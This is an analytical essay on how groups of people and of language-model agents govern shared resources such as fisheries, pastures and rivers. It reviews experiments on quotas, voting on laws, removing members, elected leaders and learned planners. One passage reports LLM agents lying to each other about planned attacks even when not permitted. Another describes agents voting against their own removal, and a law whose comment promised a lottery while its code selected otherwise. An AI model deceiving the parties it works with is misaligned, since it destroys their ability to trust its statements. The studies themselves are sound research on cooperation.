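Falk and colleagues report that groups achieved 21% of the possible gain without talking, 55% after one discussion and 73% with repeated discussions. One discussion should be enough to explain the arithmetic and agree on a quota, so the further gain from repeated discussions probably came from renewed promises and scolding. These averages do not separate the effect of promises from that of scolding, and later discussions may also have corrected misunderstandings.

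Language models can influence each other too, although it is less clear how. When Curvo and colleagues put one GPT-4o-mini agent among four DeepSeek-V3 agents, it caught 20 tons in the first month. A DeepSeek agent pointed this out and proposed a limit of 10 tons. The GPT-4o-mini agent agreed to keep to it if everyone else did, and all three runs lasted 12 months. With two GPT-4o-mini agents and three DeepSeek agents, only one run in three lasted that long, and with three GPT-4o-mini agents none did. Persuasion came too late once several agents had overfished.

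### Agents that mislead each other

Talk is less useful if agents lie. Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, using a game where agents build industry and armies while drawing on a shared biosphere. If the biosphere runs out, everyone loses. Agents can attack their neighbours to take their industry. In some versions they announce their next attack, but they do not have to do what they announced.

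Some agents misled others even when their instructions did not permit lying. Explicit permission mainly increased bluffing and diversion, not direct betrayal. The announcements still reduced the risk of extinction, although they did not stop the fighting. When agents were told the current state of the biosphere, they depleted it more slowly and lied less.

These lies were about attacks, so they do not show that agents would lie about their catches or break a fishing quota. The researchers had also misled the agents by telling them that green energy would make the biosphere regrow, when it only slowed the decline. Agents that reason well from a false account of regrowth can agree on a limit that is too high and deplete the resource even if they all keep to it.

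In GovSim, the program publishes every catch, so agents can't lie about what they have caught, though they can still lie about what they intend to catch. The human groups had less protection against lying because they saw only the total catch, but broken promises still showed up in the total.

### A quota that is no longer safe

An honest agreement can also fail because conditions have changed. If a stock h grows by a factor g after fishing, the most that the group can take without shrinking it is

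$$f = h\left(1 - \frac{1}{g}\right)$$

In the GovSim lake, where g = 2, the safe quota is 10 tons each when the stock is full but only 8 tons each when it has fallen to 80 tons. A group that overfishes once and then returns to its old quota therefore keeps depleting the lake.

This may be what happened when Curvo and colleagues put one GPT-4o-mini agent among four GPT-4-turbo agents. If one agent takes 20 tons in the first month and the others take 10 each, the lake falls to 80. If all five then take 10 a month, it falls to 60 and then to 20, and they take the last fish in the fourth month, having caught an average of 36 tons each. On average, the actual groups lasted 3.7 months and caught 32 tons per agent. The DeepSeek-V3 agents did better with the same partner, and they reduced their catches below the usual level when necessary.

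A group in this position should usually cut its quota by more than the formula requires. If each fisher takes 6 tons instead of 8 for one month, the lake refills, so everyone gives up 2 tons once in return for 2 more in every later month.

A fall in regrowth needs a different response. Suppose the lake is full, but warmer water reduces g from 2 to 1.5. The safe catch falls to 33.3 tons, or 6.7 each, even though the stock has not yet changed. The table compares three rules the group might follow.

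| Stock at the start of | 10 tons each | A tenth of the stock each | A fifteenth of the stock each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Month 2 | 75 | 75 | 100 |
| Month 3 | 37.5 | 56.3 | 100 |
| Month 4 | 0 | 42.2 | 100 |
| Total catch per fisher in 12 months | 27.5 | 38 | 80 |

The fixed quota was safe before the change but now empties the lake in three months. Taking a tenth of the stock each is more cautious because the catch falls with the stock, but it only delays the collapse until the twelfth month. Only the last rule accounts for the slower regrowth.

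Piatti and colleagues leave sudden losses of stock and changes in regrowth to future work, so their experiments do not show whether agents would revise a quota in time. The stated limit avoids this problem because the program recalculates it for the agents. People may be slow to adjust too. In the experiment by Osés-Eraso and colleagues, students who started with a rich pool barely cut back as it shrank.

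The fishers would first notice a problem when they found 75 tons of fish in the lake instead of the 100 they expected. If they know they caught 50 tons in total, they can work out that the remaining 50 grew by only half and reduce the quota accordingly. If catches are secret, they could mistake the slower regrowth for an extra catch of 12.5 tons and spend the next meeting looking for a cheat while the old quota continued to deplete the fish.

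## Who makes the rules and who may stay

The fishers in GovSim can agree on a quota, but the simulation doesn't enforce it. Rehm extended the simulation so that language-model agents can pass laws, which the program enforces. Agents can limit catches, move saved fish between members or remove a member from the fishery. In some runs, Rehm also shrank the lake until it could no longer feed everyone.

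### Five agents and a shrinking lake

Five agents fish for up to 12 rounds, and the remaining fish double as in the original game. Each agent needs 7 fish per round. An agent that catches fewer makes up the difference from its savings, and if it can't, it starves and leaves the game for good. The lake always starts with 100 fish. Its capacity either stays at 100 or falls by up to 15 per round until it reaches 65 or 56.

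| Final capacity | Sustainable catch per round | Five agents' needs | Demand-to-yield ratio | Agents the catch can feed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 35 | 0.70 | 7 |
| 65 | 32.5 | 35 | 1.08 | 4 |
| 56 | 28 | 35 | 1.25 | 4 |

At a capacity of 56, five agents without savings empty the lake even if they take only what they need. They take 35 of the 56 fish and leave 21, which double to 42. They take 35 again and leave 7, which become 14. In the third round they need 35 fish but have only 14.

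Agents can delay this by saving fish in the early rounds, while the lake is still large. When the lake's final capacity is 65, Rehm puts the average supply over the 12 rounds at exactly 35 fish per round, so all five agents can survive if they save early and adapt their catches. Rehm designed the smallest lake so that its harvest alone could not support all five. The group needs either fish saved outside the lake or fewer members.

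After fishing, the agents talk, and each may propose one law, written as a short computer program. The simulation tests each law on a copy of the current game and rejects it if, for example, it creates fish from nothing. Voters then see a one-sentence summary of the law and a list of its immediate effects. If a majority approves, the law runs automatically every round.

Rehm tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, running each one five times per condition. All five agents in a run used the same model. The table gives the share of each condition's 40 runs that lasted 12 rounds without any agent starving.

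| Final capacity | Without laws | With laws |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| 65 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 56 | 0% | 2.5% |

An agent that the others remove does not count as starved, so a run can succeed with only one member left.

When fish were plentiful, only the run with laws succeeded in 12 matched pairs, and only the run without laws succeeded in 3. If laws had no effect, a difference this large would arise by chance about 3.5% of the time. But Rehm made six comparisons (two measures of survival in each of three lakes), which makes it more likely that at least one would look significant by chance. Correcting for this raises the figure to 21%, so even the benefit under abundance is uncertain. The effect also varied by model. With laws, Claude Haiku 4.5 went from no successes to four in five runs, while Mistral Small 4 fell from three to one.

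### Why agents rejected removal

The agents thought of removing members but rarely voted for it. Across the three lakes, they made 2,171 valid proposals.

| Type of law | Share of proposals | Share that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Catch limits | 46.6% | 35.4% |
| Help for members in need | 29.5% | 23.4% |
| Removal, with the victim named on the ballot | 16.9% | 1.6% |
| Removal under a condition not yet met | 4.5% | 7.1% |

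Self-interest explains some of this. Authors wrote almost all removal laws as general rules, such as removing whoever came last on the list, and often didn't know whom a law would remove until it was tested. In the smallest lake, authors without extended reasoning supported their own law 66% of the time when it removed others, but 19% of the time when it removed the authors themselves.

Even agents who would have kept their place usually voted no. In the smallest lake, agents voted yes 6% of the time on laws that would remove them and 18% of the time on laws that would spare them. Of these laws, 118 named agents to remove, and 91 of those would have removed two or more at once, although a full lake could feed four.

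Only one of those 91 passed. A group of five Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents voted 3–2 to remove four of its members, including the law's author, and three of those four voted in favour. Of the runs with the smallest lake and ordinary voting, this was the only one in which nobody starved. A comment in the law described a fair lottery, but the code chose members by how long they had been in the game.

### The same removal, now or later

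To find out what made removal unacceptable, Rehm took a law from one of the runs and changed when it took effect. If the stock falls to a set level, this law limits every catch to the bare minimum and removes any agent who still falls short. In one version, the set level was above the current stock, so the law would remove an agent at once, and the ballot named that agent. In the other, the level was 10 fish, so the law would have no immediate effect. Approval was 8% for the first version and 55% for the second.

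Rehm also tested versions that helped the same agent instead of removing it. These won 60% approval when they took effect at once and 63% when they did not. Voters therefore had little objection to an immediate law as such. A further experiment separated the timing from the name:

| | Victim not named | Victim named |
|---|---|---|
| Removal now | 15.0% | 9.3% |
| Removal later, if the stock falls to 10 | 55.0% | 33.0% |

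Timing affected approval more than naming did. Naming mattered mostly to voters who saw their own name. For a later removal, naming the voter cut approval from 54% to 15%, while naming someone else cut it only from 56% to 51%.

Two thirds of the voters who saw a summary of the later version mentioned the removal when they explained their vote, so most of them had noticed it. When Rehm showed voters the full code instead, even more mentioned it, and approval fell to 4% for immediate removal and 35% for later removal.

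The two versions also differ in substance, because the later removal may never happen. A voter could reasonably oppose removing a member today but accept it as a last resort. At 10 fish, however, the last resort comes too late. If even one agent takes 7, the remaining 3 double to only 6, which is less than that agent needs in the next round.

A law that triggers earlier can work. In a run with extended reasoning, Sonnet agents passed a law that, once the stock fell below 60% of capacity, would cut membership to the number a full lake could feed. Nobody was at immediate risk when they voted. The law removed a member the next round, and nobody starved in the remaining rounds. Across Rehm's runs in the smallest lake, all seven groups that removed a member within the first three rounds avoided starvation, compared with one of the six that waited until the seventh round or later. There were few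 groups, and those that acted early may already have been doing better.

The models' willingness to sacrifice themselves also depended on what they were told. In a separate test with the smallest lake, they accepted their own immediate removal on 34% of ballots. A note about duty to the community raised this to 91%, and a note about self-interest lowered it to 2.5%. The duty note also endorsed removal and promised that sacrifice would be rewarded, so the appeal to duty may not explain the whole increase.

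### More reasoning, a single ruler or a treasury

Rehm tried three changes in the smallest lake: letting agents reason at length before proposing and voting, letting one agent enact laws without a vote, and starting the group with a treasury of 100 fish.

| Condition | Runs without starvation | How the successful groups survived |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary voting | 1 of 40 | removed four members |
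| Extended reasoning | 11 of 40 | removed members in all 11 |
| Single ruler | 6 of 40 | not reported separately |
| Treasury | 11 of 40 | kept all five members in 10 |

Extended reasoning and the treasury led to the same success rate but very different outcomes for members. With extended reasoning, agents passed 13% of the removal laws that named a victim and 56% of those that did not. With the treasury, they rarely proposed immediate removals and shared out the saved fish instead.

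The treasury of 100 fish was large enough to make the choice unnecessary. Five agents living on a full lake of 56 fall 7 fish short each round, so the treasury could cover the gap for 14 rounds, and the game lasts 12. If the shortage were permanent, the treasury would only postpone the choice.

Even with enough fish in store, 29 of the 40 groups failed, and all 11 successes came from three of the eight models. Agents still had to avoid overfishing and pass a working law to pay out the treasury. One group adopted a law that credited poor members with fish but did not deduct those fish from the treasury. The law passed its test because nobody was poor at the time. Later, whenever a member needed help, the simulation cancelled the payment.

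Single rulers enacted every removal law they proposed, yet their groups did not do significantly better than groups that voted, so voting was not the only obstacle. Rulers also passed fewer laws, averaging 3.3 per run, compared with 3.7 under ordinary voting and 10.6 with extended reasoning. A ruler with extended reasoning might do better, but Rehm did not test one.

### Leaders who cannot give orders

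In *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*, Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) gave GovSim agents leaders with less power. In most of their runs, eight agents shared a lake for up to six cycles. In each cycle, candidates with personalities ranging from altruistic to competitive proposed plans, and the other agents elected a leader from among them. The leader's plan guided the group, but every agent still chose its own catch in private.

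Across all models and settings, groups with elected leaders lasted 129% longer than groups without leaders and caught 55% more fish. They also lasted 35% longer than groups with a permanent leader. That average, however, combines good and bad permanent leaders, as the results for GPT-4o agents with instructions to be truthful show:

| Leader | Cycles survived, out of 6 | Group's total catch |
|---|---|---|
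| None | 1.9 | 118 |
| Elected | 4.5 | 179 |
| Permanent, prosocial | 5.8 | 221 |
| Permanent, competitive | 1.1 | 101 |

Groups given a prosocial leader, one who values the group's catch as well as its own, did better here than groups that elected their leader. The advantage of elections is that a group does not have to know in advance which leader is prosocial. Voters generally chose prosocial or altruistic candidates and often gave competitive ones no votes.

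The effect of leadership is hard to isolate because leaders also fish. The permanent competitive leader took about 35 fish per cycle, more than a third of a full lake, so it did much of the damage itself. The number of fish left after each harvest was multiplied by a random factor between one and three, but Faulkner and colleagues did not compare richer lakes with poorer ones. The Ethiopian forest game, played by people, provides better evidence on elections under scarcity.

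### Rules from debate and rules from a search

Agents can write their own rules or be given them. *Internal vs. External* (Niranjani, Kumar and Tan, 2026) compares rules that agents debated and voted on with rules from an evolutionary search, in which a program repeatedly varies a set of rules and keeps the versions that work best. In one of the paper's three games, each of six players receives 10 tokens per round and decides how many to put into a shared pool. The pool grows by half, and the players split it equally. A player who contributes a token gets back only a quarter of it, but the group gains half a token.

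The search found a strict set of rules under which players contribute all 10 tokens and pay to punish anyone who gives less. Debating agents preferred minimum contributions, small penalties and appeals to fairness. In 30 runs across the three games, they never proposed that members pay to punish each other. On a scale that combines productivity, survival and lack of harm, the evolved rules scored 0.47 and the debated rules 0.38.

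Niranjani and colleagues then changed the game so that the pool shrank by a quarter instead of growing. Contributing now destroyed value, but the evolved rules still required all 10 tokens and scored 0.48. Groups that debated their rules under the new conditions scored 0.54, and groups with no rules scored 0.51. Since the researchers did not repeat the search under these conditions, the result supports revising rules over keeping them unchanged, regardless of who writes them.

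### Planners that share out the pool

A planner can also allocate the resource directly. Koster, Pîslar and colleagues trained such a planner by reinforcement learning and tested it with groups of four people (*Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, 2025). The shared pool holds up to 200 units. In each round, the planner divides some or all of it among the players, who keep part of their share as pay and return the rest, which then grows by 40%. If each player receives 50 units and returns about 36, the pool refills and each keeps about 14.

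Two simple rules worked badly. Under equal shares, players could keep everything and still receive a full share next time, and only 5% of games lasted all 40 rounds. When shares were proportional to what each player had just returned, 60% of games lasted, but never with all four players. Anyone who returned nothing once received nothing from then on.

The researchers trained their planner on neural networks that imitated human players and rewarded it for the group's total earnings. With new human players, 65% of its games lasted, and all four players were still active at the end of 55% of those games.

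The planner offered more and divided it more equally when the pool was large, but when the pool was low, it was harsher towards players who returned little. When players returned nothing, it typically gave them nothing for one to five rounds, then brought them back with a generous offer. Koster and colleagues confirmed the role of the pool's size by giving the planner false information about it in games with simulated players.

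They also condensed this behaviour into a simple rule. If the pool holds R units, the planner divides a fraction

$$w = \left(\frac{R}{200}\right)^{22}$$

of it equally, and the rest in proportion to what each player last returned. The equal part is 100% of a full pool, 32% at 190 units, 10% at 180 and almost nothing at 150. In a direct comparison, this rule earned players about as much as the learned planner and left them more equal. Players also preferred it and found it easier to understand.

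Excluding less generous players when the pool was low made sense because the pool could recover. Returned units always grew by 40%, so a few rounds that favoured generous players rebuilt the pool, and the planner could then readmit the others. Excluded players lost only some pay. If they had needed an allocation every round to survive, as Rehm's agents did, even a short exclusion could have been fatal.

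A different setting produced nearly the opposite policy. In *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games*, Oin, Zou and Wang (2026) simulated agents who share small, overlapping pools with their neighbours and need minimum savings before they can contribute. Their planner usually gave contributions more weight than equal shares, but it shifted towards equal shares when the agents around a pool were poor. Helping poor agents lets them contribute again, whereas Koster's planner mainly had to stop players from draining the pool. The learned planner became less stable on unfamiliar networks over longer periods. A simpler rule based on it, which also used each agent's number of neighbours, kept cooperation high.

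### Pastures and a river

Communities often decide who may use a resource long before it runs short. Most of the field evidence that Cox and colleagues reviewed supports defining membership clearly and giving members a say in the rules. However, their counts do not separate plentiful resources from scarce ones, so they cannot show whether either principle helps a community get through a shortage.

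Baur and Nax (2021), in *Measures against the abandonment of common property summer pastures*, describe 126 cattle farmers in Grindelwald, Switzerland, who belong to seven corporations, each with its own firmly bounded grazing territory. A farmer usually owes eight hours of communal work for every cow sent to the summer pasture, so heavier users do more to maintain it. Farmers can also keep some of their cows on private land, which reduces use of the shared pasture without expelling anyone. Rehm's agents had no such option once they were down to 7 fish each.

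Rules made during scarcity can stay in place after it ends, as can quotas set during abundance. The Grindelwald pastures are now underused, with farmers sending about 1,270 animals to land that can carry 1,348. Baur and Nax suggest that the rules that once protected the pastures from overgrazing may need an overhaul.

The states that rely on the Colorado River failed to divide a shortage themselves. In June 2026, during the river's worst water year on record, their negotiations were deadlocked, as Myskow reported in *Feds Will Soon Impose New Framework on Colorado River* (2026). The federal government said it would impose a plan if they could not agree. By August, the reservoirs were at record lows. The government then ordered Arizona, California and Nevada to cut their combined use by 1.25 million acre-feet (about 1.5 billion cubic metres) a year for two years, according to Wallace (2026),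 in *New Colorado River rules require Lower Basin cutbacks*.

The plan allowed voluntary reductions upstream, as Bolster explained in *Federal plan makes steep Colorado River water cuts* (2026). KUNC's *Colorado is spared from mandatory cuts as feds finalize Colorado River rules* (2026) adds that opponents can challenge the decision in court. The case shows that a long-established group of users can reach a shortage without an accepted way to share the losses, though it does not show that a federal plan is better than an agreement.

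### Dividing a shortage

A quota is easiest to accept when it leaves everyone better off than a collapse would. In Rehm's largest lake, an equal quota gives each agent 10 fish a round, more than the 7 it needs. In the smallest lake, it gives each agent only 5.6. A rule that keeps four agents alive there has to specify which four, and the fifth has no selfish reason to accept it.

Better coordination cannot remove this conflict. *Deep mechanism design* suggests that a planner might steer users towards a good equilibrium, but in the smallest lake no equilibrium lets all five agents live on the harvest indefinitely without outside supplies.

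The agents could still agree before they know who will lose. If they decide early to remove one member by lottery, each has an 80% chance of staying, which is better than a collapse that starves everyone. Such a law must be triggered while the lake can still feed four. The other four must also uphold it after the draw, but Rehm's agents were reluctant to remove a named colleague even when they were safe themselves.

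In some shortages, a group can adopt a less drastic rule, as the Taos Valley did when it switched to covering every member's basic needs. This works as long as there is enough water for those needs. When there isn't, a reserve can support the whole group for a limited time while some members perhaps find another livelihood. In Rehm's tests, however, telling voters that a removed agent would succeed in another profession raised approval of removing someone else by only about one percentage point.
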